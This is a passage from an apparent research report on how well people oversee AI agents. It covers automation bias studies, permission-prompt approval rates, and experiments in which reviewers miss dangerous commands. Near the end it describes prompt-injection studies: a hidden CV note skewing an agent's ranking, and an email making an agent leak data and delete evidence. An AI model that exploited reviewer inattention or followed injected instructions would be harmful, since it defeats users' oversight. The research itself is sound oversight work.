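Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A rejected applicant who believes the agent misread her qualifications needs someone with the authority to reconsider and change the decision. That person doesn't have to be good at finding errors among 400 applications, because the applicant points out the error herself and can supply the missing certificate. This argument for oversight is strong when a decision affects an identifiable person who learns of it in time and can challenge it. It is much weaker for the shop's deletion, since customers might discover the loss months later and nobody could restore the records by reconsidering the decision.

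Accountability is another purpose. A company whose named employee must be able to stop the agent can't easily claim that nobody was responsible for the harm. But Elish's objection applies here. Naming someone is fair only if they had the information, time and authority to refuse, and a company that names an overworked reviewer may have found someone to blame without making anyone more careful. Article 26 helps a little, because a deployer whose reviewer lacks competence, authority or support has broken its own duty, whatever the reviewer did.

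Lawmakers can write a better duty. Green wouldn't simply remove the humans but would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review the agency's case before it adopted the algorithm. Under such a rule, the shop would have to test whether its engineers refuse harmful deletions before it relied on their approval. If they refused only one in ten, it would have to improve the checkpoint, restrict the agent's permissions or abandon the plan.

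Such a rule needs a threshold, and it is hard to choose one that suits both password resets and medical decisions. Companies could also train their reviewers for the test, or run it when reviewers have little other work. A regulator could reasonably start by requiring companies to measure and report the catch rate without setting a minimum, which would at least make it harder for a company to present a 5% catch rate as human control.

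## What is automation bias, and how strong is it?

Most early experiments on how well people check automated systems used simulated cockpits. Later ones gave doctors and other professionals advice from AI.

### Two kinds of error and a common cause

Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice.

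Suppose the online shop has software that warns engineers about dangerous database commands. If it doesn't warn about the deletion of customer records, and the engineer therefore doesn't look closely, she makes an omission error. If the agent recommends the deletion and she approves it without checking what else is in those records, she makes a commission error. A permission prompt mostly creates a risk of commission errors, because the agent asks only about actions it has already selected.

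Complacency concerns how closely people watch a reliable system, while automation bias concerns how they decide, although one often leads to the other.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explained both complacency and automation bias mainly by attention. People who supervise automation usually have other work to do at the same time, and they give that work more of their attention when the automation has been going well. Usually nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit until they notice a failure and become more careful again. The review also distinguished two ways people end up following wrong advice, known as a commission error. Some never look at the information that contradicts the advice, while others look at it without taking it in. The review found these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone doesn't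 remove complacency.

A mistake made with an automated aid isn't necessarily automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake alone. The strength of the bias is easiest to judge when researchers compare people with and without the aid on the same cases:

*b* = 1 − (share of problems caught with the aid, when the aid fails) / (share caught without the aid)

If people catch 80% of certain problems alone but only 60% when an aid has missed them, *b* is 25%, meaning they miss a quarter of the problems they would have caught alone. Many experiments don't test people without the aid, so their results are harder to interpret.

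### The cockpit experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

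After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well regardless of the routine's reliability. This fits the attentional explanation and suggests that an engineer who does her own work while an agent runs is in a worse position to notice its failures than one who only watches it.

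Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that included a group without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was right for 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

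The table gives the average number of correct responses, partly worked out from the totals that Skitka reported.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events** that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **6 events** that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| **6 events** with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events in the second row, while those without it missed 3%. By the measure above, *b* is 39%. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The unaided students had no wrong instructions to follow, which is probably why they seem to have full marks in the third row.)

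On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that a system makes mistakes therefore doesn't seem enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved the total score by five events, but whether it was a good aid depends on how serious the errors are. Students gave about 0.13 more correct responses for each event the aid handled properly and about 0.52 fewer for each one it got wrong. If all errors were equally serious, the aid would therefore help as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. If missing one of the aid's failures were ten times as serious as missing a routine event, the limit would be about 2%, and this aid, which failed on 12%, would have done more harm than good.

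The total is discouraging evidence about oversight. Software that carried out every instruction from the aid would have got 88 events right. Having a student read the aid's instructions and press the buttons added less than one correct response in a hundred.

### Does a second person help?

The second experiment in the report, published in 2000, tested whether two people would do better than one. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of a pair had to monitor the display, but only one flew, and the other solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals.

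One possible reason is that each person relied on the other as well as on the aid. Both also saw the same display and instructions. A second engineer who receives the same prompt may therefore add little. The EU AI Act's rule for biometric identification is better designed in this respect, because it requires two people to verify a match separately.

The experiment also bears on Article 14 of the Act, which calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka told some of the students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 among students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

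Students with little at stake may be less careful than professionals. But crews of trained pilots also showed automation bias in a related NASA simulation, although it had no single-pilot group for comparison.

### Radiologists with AI advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional experience protects people from wrong AI advice. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a grade they believed was from a new AI system. The first ten of these supplied grades were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

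| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI grade was right | Correct when the AI grade was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that reports these figures, warns against applying them directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The radiologists never read the images without advice, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly alone. If correct advice raised the figures in the left column, the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice.

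In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. That makes *b* about 45%, close to the figure for Skitka's students.

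Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second across the image, down from 0.47, a small drop compared with the loss of almost half their detections. The readers may have mostly looked at the images but taken in less of what they saw, as Parasuraman and Manzey described, though an average over the whole image can't show whether they looked at the tumour.

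But the readers did better with AI when it wrongly marked a healthy breast as suspicious. They correctly judged 39% of these cases normal, up from 21% without AI. They may have followed the AI selectively. The tool also displayed a score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured them. They may also have been less inclined to call anything cancer in the second round, which would explain part of both results.

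The study was also a small pilot in which the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers urged caution in interpreting the results. In a separate Milan study, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in only about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The size of the effect varies with the task and the advice.

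AI can also help radiologists read mammograms, so these findings don't show that it makes mammography worse overall. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published in *Radiology* a week after the eye-tracking results appeared there, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of specialists. An earlier eye-tracking study found that AI helped radiologists pay more attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. This is useful when the AI marks the right areas, but it can also make a radiologist overlook a tumour elsewhere.

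### Doctors with language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make their mistakes more convincing than a wrong grade on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

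Doctors with the sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

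Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that evidence for automation bias in tasks with generative AI "has accumulated" since January 2025. They also found little long-term research on how people use these systems, and most of the experiments above lasted a few hours at most.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also rely on automation too little. In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called excessive reliance "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". Disuse often follows false alarms. If the shop's screening software warned about every harmless command, the engineer would learn to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones.

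Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found what looks like disuse among 50 American doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access to GPT-4 therefore seem to have ignored a lot of good advice or failed to ask for it effectively. Later trials found more benefit, particularly when doctors had training or the AI was part of a collaborative workflow, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

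Some experiments have found no automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), who ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory algorithms had made them more alert.

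These results narrow the claim about automation bias but don't refute it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. An engineer who was equally careless in approving deletion commands from colleagues and from agents would show no automation bias by that test, but the order histories would still be lost.

Reliance also varies with people's knowledge of AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some reviewers worse at their job, although an experiment about aircraft is only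 weak evidence for that.

### Are people and AI better together?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have compared the overall performance of people, AI and the two combined. They usually express each difference as an effect size, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from experiments with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

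*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), so a typical person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

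A human-AI combination can fall short because people follow bad advice or because they reject good advice, and a single average doesn't separate the two. The average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A reviewer who delays or wrongly refuses many harmless actions could lower average performance and still be worth having if they stop the one command that would destroy the order histories. The meta-analyses do rule out the assumption that adding a person to a good AI system will generally improve the results.

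Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This is only a correlation across experiments, but it suggests that reviewing an AI's finished work is one of the less effective ways to involve a person.

### Can it be rational not to check?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that psychologists had been too quick to call people complacent. Anyone monitoring several things has to divide their attention, and should look least often at whatever seldom fails. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would therefore have to show that a person checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming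 the operator.

In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. Someone who glanced at it every 30 seconds would see only a third of these events. Whether that is too few depends on how often they happen, how much it matters to miss one, and what the person would have to neglect in order to look more often.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this standard to data from an earlier experiment by calculating the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than this optimum. This is some evidence that complacency exists even by Moray and Inagaki's stricter definition.

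Commission errors are harder to excuse, because Skitka's students could have checked the aid's instructions against correct gauges. But the instructions were right 94% of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to only 82% of routine events. A student who wanted a high score could reasonably have followed every instruction and concentrated on the joystick task.

The objection is a good reason not to blame reviewers, but it doesn't make their approval any safer. Suppose the shop's engineer needs ten minutes to check a command properly, and one command in a thousand would cause a $50,000 loss. She would spend about 167 hours checking for each harmful command, which costs $20,000 at the $2 a minute used earlier for her time. Careful checking would therefore save the shop money if she caught more than 40% of the harmful commands. But if her manager judges her by how much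 code she finishes, checking is a bad use of her own time. It would be rational for her to approve commands quickly even though this loses the shop money, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't change her incentives.

### What carries over to agents

The conditions that produced complacency in the simulators are common in work with agents. The engineer has other tasks, the agent is right most of the time, and accepting its proposal is usually easier than checking it. The findings apply most directly to someone who watches an agent and can step in, because the simulator participants had a similar job.

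Checking an agent's work is often harder. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate, but the engineer may have to query a database and read several files to judge one command. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review of clinical software that identified the effort of checking as one influence on automation bias. A radiologist has the original image and can read it without help, whereas an engineer who didn't investigate the fault herself may know less about it than is in the agent's log.

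The aids and AI systems in these experiments also made errors unusually often, partly because researchers need enough failures to measure. They were wrong in 12% of Skitka's events, 30% of Dratsch's later mammograms and 47% of Taib's cases. Agents doing routine work are probably wrong less often, which means fewer chances for harm, but reviewers who almost never see an error may also be less ready for one. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

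The biggest difference is that most of the experiments tested one piece of advice at a time. A mistake about one mammogram doesn't alter the next one, but an agent's early misdiagnosis can make all its later commands look sensible. But a later step can also reveal an error in time for the reviewer to prevent lasting damage. Experiments on single decisions don't measure the net effect, which is why experiments with actual agents matter.

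Even without such effects, long sequences demand much more of a reviewer. If each action is harmful with probability *p*, and a reviewer catches harmful actions at a rate *d*, the chance that at least one gets through in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and the agent takes a thousand actions. With no reviewer, the chance of at least one harmful action is 63%. If a reviewer stops 35% of harmful actions, the rate at which Skitka's students resisted wrong instructions, the chance falls only to 48%. The reviewer would have to catch about 95% of harmful actions to bring it below 5%, far more than Skitka's students or Taib's mammogram readers caught when their systems failed.

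## Do people stop harmful actions when an agent asks for approval?

Usually they don't. In three experiments published in 2026, reviewers stopped between one in seven and three in four of the harmful actions they saw. The lowest figure came from the experiment most like ordinary work with a coding agent. Many users also change their settings so the agent no longer asks for approval.

### How people use permission prompts

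In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models, in Claude Code and through its programming interface, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users of Claude Code ran it with full auto-approval, meaning no permission prompts at all, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, Blockchain News reported. (A turn is the work an agent does before it hands back to the user.)

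Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. But part of the difference may have other causes. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit them once they knew the product, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026). People who distrust the agent also probably stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

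Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for a checkpoint when the action can't be undone. An engineer watching the online shop's agent can stop it while it rewrites the wrong file, but a command that deletes customer records may finish before she has read it.

Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted turns, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust contributed as well as better models. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki.

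In August, Anthropic announced that an automated reviewer would replace permission prompts as the default in most Claude Code plans. Users had approved 97% of these prompts, according to figures it published, although they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Many had also loosened the rules on what the agent could do without asking.

| What users did | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active users of the command-line version |
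| Bypassed permissions at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Began work with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

Some of the rules in the first row were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the program can delete files itself. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so between about 24% and 48% of active users had given the agent almost free use of the shell.

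The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Auto-approval, which skips prompts, was a contributing factor in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. These counts can't show how risky auto-approval is per session, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

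### What developers report about their own habits

Developers vary in how closely they say they read permission requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of 107 practitioners said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at the requests that matter most, those to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

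*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shop's engineer might therefore check every line of the receipts fix and still approve the deletion without close review, since it would never appear in the code she was checking.

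Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey doesn't show why, but people who work with agents most intensively may both hear more stories and have less patience for prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully captured that intensity.

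### The swapped command

Anthropic's August report included an experiment in which the researchers knew which actions were harmful, so they could count how many harmful actions people approved. Surveys and usage logs can't show this, because nobody knows which of the approved actions were harmful.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

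Overall, the testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The decline is less certain because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it chose the position of the command at random. If sessions with many prompts belonged mostly to people who clicked quickly, some of the decline would be due to that difference rather than fatigue. The late group may also have been small. If it had 100 members, a rate of 5% would mean five refusals, and the true rate could be from about 2% to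 11%. Even 11% is well below 17%, so a real difference is likely unless the group was smaller still.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts in daily use. If testers refused harmless prompts about as often, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than a harmless one, so their review would have stopped few more dangerous commands than refusing 3% of prompts at random.

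### Would developers do better on their own projects?

Several features of the experiment could make its catch rate higher or lower than the rate in real work.

| Feature | Likely effect on the catch rate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The project wasn't the testers' own. | Lowers it | They had nothing to lose, and may not have known which files mattered. |
| They worked in a test environment. | Lowers it | A destructive command does little damage there. |
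| They knew someone was evaluating them. | Probably raises it | People tend to be more careful when observed, although testers who thought speed counted might have hurried. |
| The command was clearly dangerous. | Raises it | Many harmful commands look like part of the task, as the shop's deletion did. |
| Each tester saw only one dangerous command. | May lower it slightly | Nobody could become more careful after an earlier scare. |
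| Anthropic was arguing for a product change. | May lower it | The company had a reason to favour a design that made manual approval look weak, and to publish the result. |

The test environment is probably the most serious problem. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester might have understood the dangerous command and sensibly decided that it didn't matter. But the safe environment can't easily explain the decline, because it was just as safe at the fiftieth prompt as at the fifth. Inattention explains the decline better, unless the testers only gradually came to see the environment as safe.

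The testers' skill is also uncertain, which matters because someone who doesn't write software for a living might not recognise a dangerous shell command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but developers in its chart caption.

Because the company has an interest in the outcome, a replication would be useful, preferably one that publishes the commands and the instructions given to testers. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the result, since a vendor collected the answers and the effect is large enough to leave a lot of room for error. Even if developers working on their own projects rejected clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

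Evidence from real projects is limited. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions therefore do get past manual approval when people have something to lose. But the figure doesn't measure how often users stop harmful actions, because it excludes the ones they refused and flagged sessions aren't typical.

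Each tester had only one command, so the same 13.6% could also result from a few careful people catching nearly everything or from everyone catching a small share. If such careful people exist and the shop can identify them, it could assign database approvals to an engineer who is one of them.

### When reviewing is the whole job

People did much better in two smaller experiments in which they had nothing to do except approve or refuse.

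*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions: 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. Thirty-four participants had to approve or refuse each action separately. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of those that went beyond the tasks, taking an average of about eight seconds per action.

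Participants' refusals depended heavily on what the agent tried to do. Thirty of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since many people would welcome the phone call even though they hadn't asked for it. Excluding the call raises the share of unrequested actions that participants stopped from 60% to 68%.

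The other experiment, by Hossain and colleagues, compared approval screens. The table includes the weakest screen, which showed a short description of the action, and the strongest, which showed the ledger of consequences.

| Reviewers | Their task | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | Coding | 1 in a whole session | 14% |
| 34 people from outside the software industry | Reviewing an agent's actions | 7 of 18 | 60% |
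| 20 volunteers with short descriptions | Reviewing an agent's actions | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| 20 volunteers with the ledger | Reviewing an agent's actions | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern matches the 1993 cockpit simulations, in which people did best when monitoring was their only task. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also had code to write, and they had little reason to expect a dangerous command, whereas someone who sees a questionable request every two or three actions soon learns to look for them. In both respects, Anthropic's experiment is closer to the working day of the shop's engineer, so its low figure is probably a better guide to her performance than the higher ones, even though the project was artificial.

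Participants' sense of control was a poor guide to how many unrequested actions were blocked. In the simulated day, they reported high control under all three permission systems tested, including the one that blocked the fewest. Participants who had set their own standing rules were later asked to approve 56 actions that they had said, before the simulation, an agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

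### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent is a different task from answering its prompts, because the watcher has to decide when something is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a CHI 2026 paper, using websites with dark patterns. These are designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data.

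Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one type of manipulation. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight, so each result comes from about 11 people. Participants watched recordings of the agent so that its behaviour was the same for everyone. They approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play, and objected by skipping the task. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

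According to the paper's text, supervision reduced the risk of manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a worse result in 2. On average across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when alone and 85% of the time when supervising.

Much of that success was due to the agent. In a separate test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Looking at these two groups of tasks separately shows how much the supervisors helped.

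| Type of manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator avoided it unaided** (average of 11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| **Operator stopped to ask:** | | |
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

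If the recordings went the same way as the separate test, supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on the five tasks where the agent left the decision to them. That was still better than the 33% they managed alone on the same tasks. One reason for the improvement is that skipping a task counted as avoiding the manipulation. Tang and colleagues observed that participants often abandoned a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Abandoning a task had no consequences for them in the study, but at home they would have gone without whatever they were trying to buy.

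Supervisors were also less likely to notice manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, meaning that people looked only at the parts of the page the agent was working on. One participant said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess the agent's reasons because the screen showed only its actions. With so few participants, the percentages for single tasks are rough, but both the numbers and the interviews are consistent with narrowed attention.

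People do even worse when an attacker controls the agent and nothing on the screen seems wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job applicants. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. When the only protection was a general warning at the start, participants noticed something unusual, or thought they might have, 8.6% of the time. An alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious raised this to 25%.

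Technical experts did no better than other participants. With the general warning, they noticed 6.8% of attacks, while the others noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues think experts trusted the agent's process because they were busy judging the quality of its work, but the gap is too small to need a special explanation. The exact rates may be off, because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. Noticing an attack is also different from refusing an action, but a reviewer who doesn't notice that the agent is compromised will refuse its harmful requests only by luck or because a request looks wrong in itself.

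### Why do people reject plans but approve actions?

Claude Code's users reject 13 times as large a share of plans as of permission prompts, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain why they approve most permission prompts. There are at least four possible explanations for the difference.

Plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. A plan can be too complicated, miss the point or cover more than the user wanted, while most permission prompts concern safe, routine commands. If 3% of commands and 39% of plans were bad, perfect reviewers would reject them at exactly the observed rates. This probably explains much of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the commands that clearly deserved refusal.

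People may also care more about the agent's direction than about the risk of a single step. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may just be rarer than misunderstandings, so this doesn't prove that developers care less about them. Still, a plan sets the agent's direction, so developers who reject one are doing the part of the job they find most worthwhile.

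A third explanation is that plans are easier to judge. They are usually written in ordinary language and concern a goal that the user chose, whereas a shell command may run a script whose effects aren't visible in the command itself. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers stopped more harmful requests when the screen gave them the facts they needed, which supports this explanation.

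Finally, users see far fewer plans than approval requests. An agent might present one plan and then ask for dozens of approvals, each of which interrupts whatever else the user is doing. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that repetition matters. In the simulated day, however, participants who saw only ten of the 18 requests, because a model had approved the rest, were no more careful. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this isn't strong evidence against fatigue.

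An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by hiding harmful steps in both plans and permission prompts. If users reject plans mainly because they dislike the approach, they might approve a sensible plan with one dangerous step about as readily as they approve a dangerous command. If users pay closer attention to plans, they should catch many more of the harmful steps in plans than in permission prompts.

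## Do people find the errors in work an agent has finished?

People who give an agent a long task tend to leave it running and check the result when it stops. They usually notice if a test fails or something is obviously missing. When the work looks complete, they miss roughly half or more of the errors.

### Reviewing a result instead of a step

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company a computer use agent called Magentic-UI. Eight of them wanted to do other work while it ran, largely because it was slow. This is sensible, since watching every step takes as long as the task itself.

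A permission prompt shows the reviewer one action and holds it until she answers. A finished task may include hundreds of actions, with nothing to mark the one that went wrong. But when the task is finished, the reviewer can see how the steps fit together, run the code herself and do the review when she isn't busy.

Reviewing an agent's finished work prevents harm only if someone can still reject it. At the online shop, a colleague who finds a fault in the agent's code before release prevents the harm. But if an engineer discovers after the run that the agent has deleted the older customer records, they can only look for a backup.

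Permission prompts tend to lead people to make commission errors. Someone who reviews finished work can make these too, but can also make an omission error by assuming that nothing is wrong because no test failed.

### How developers check an agent's work

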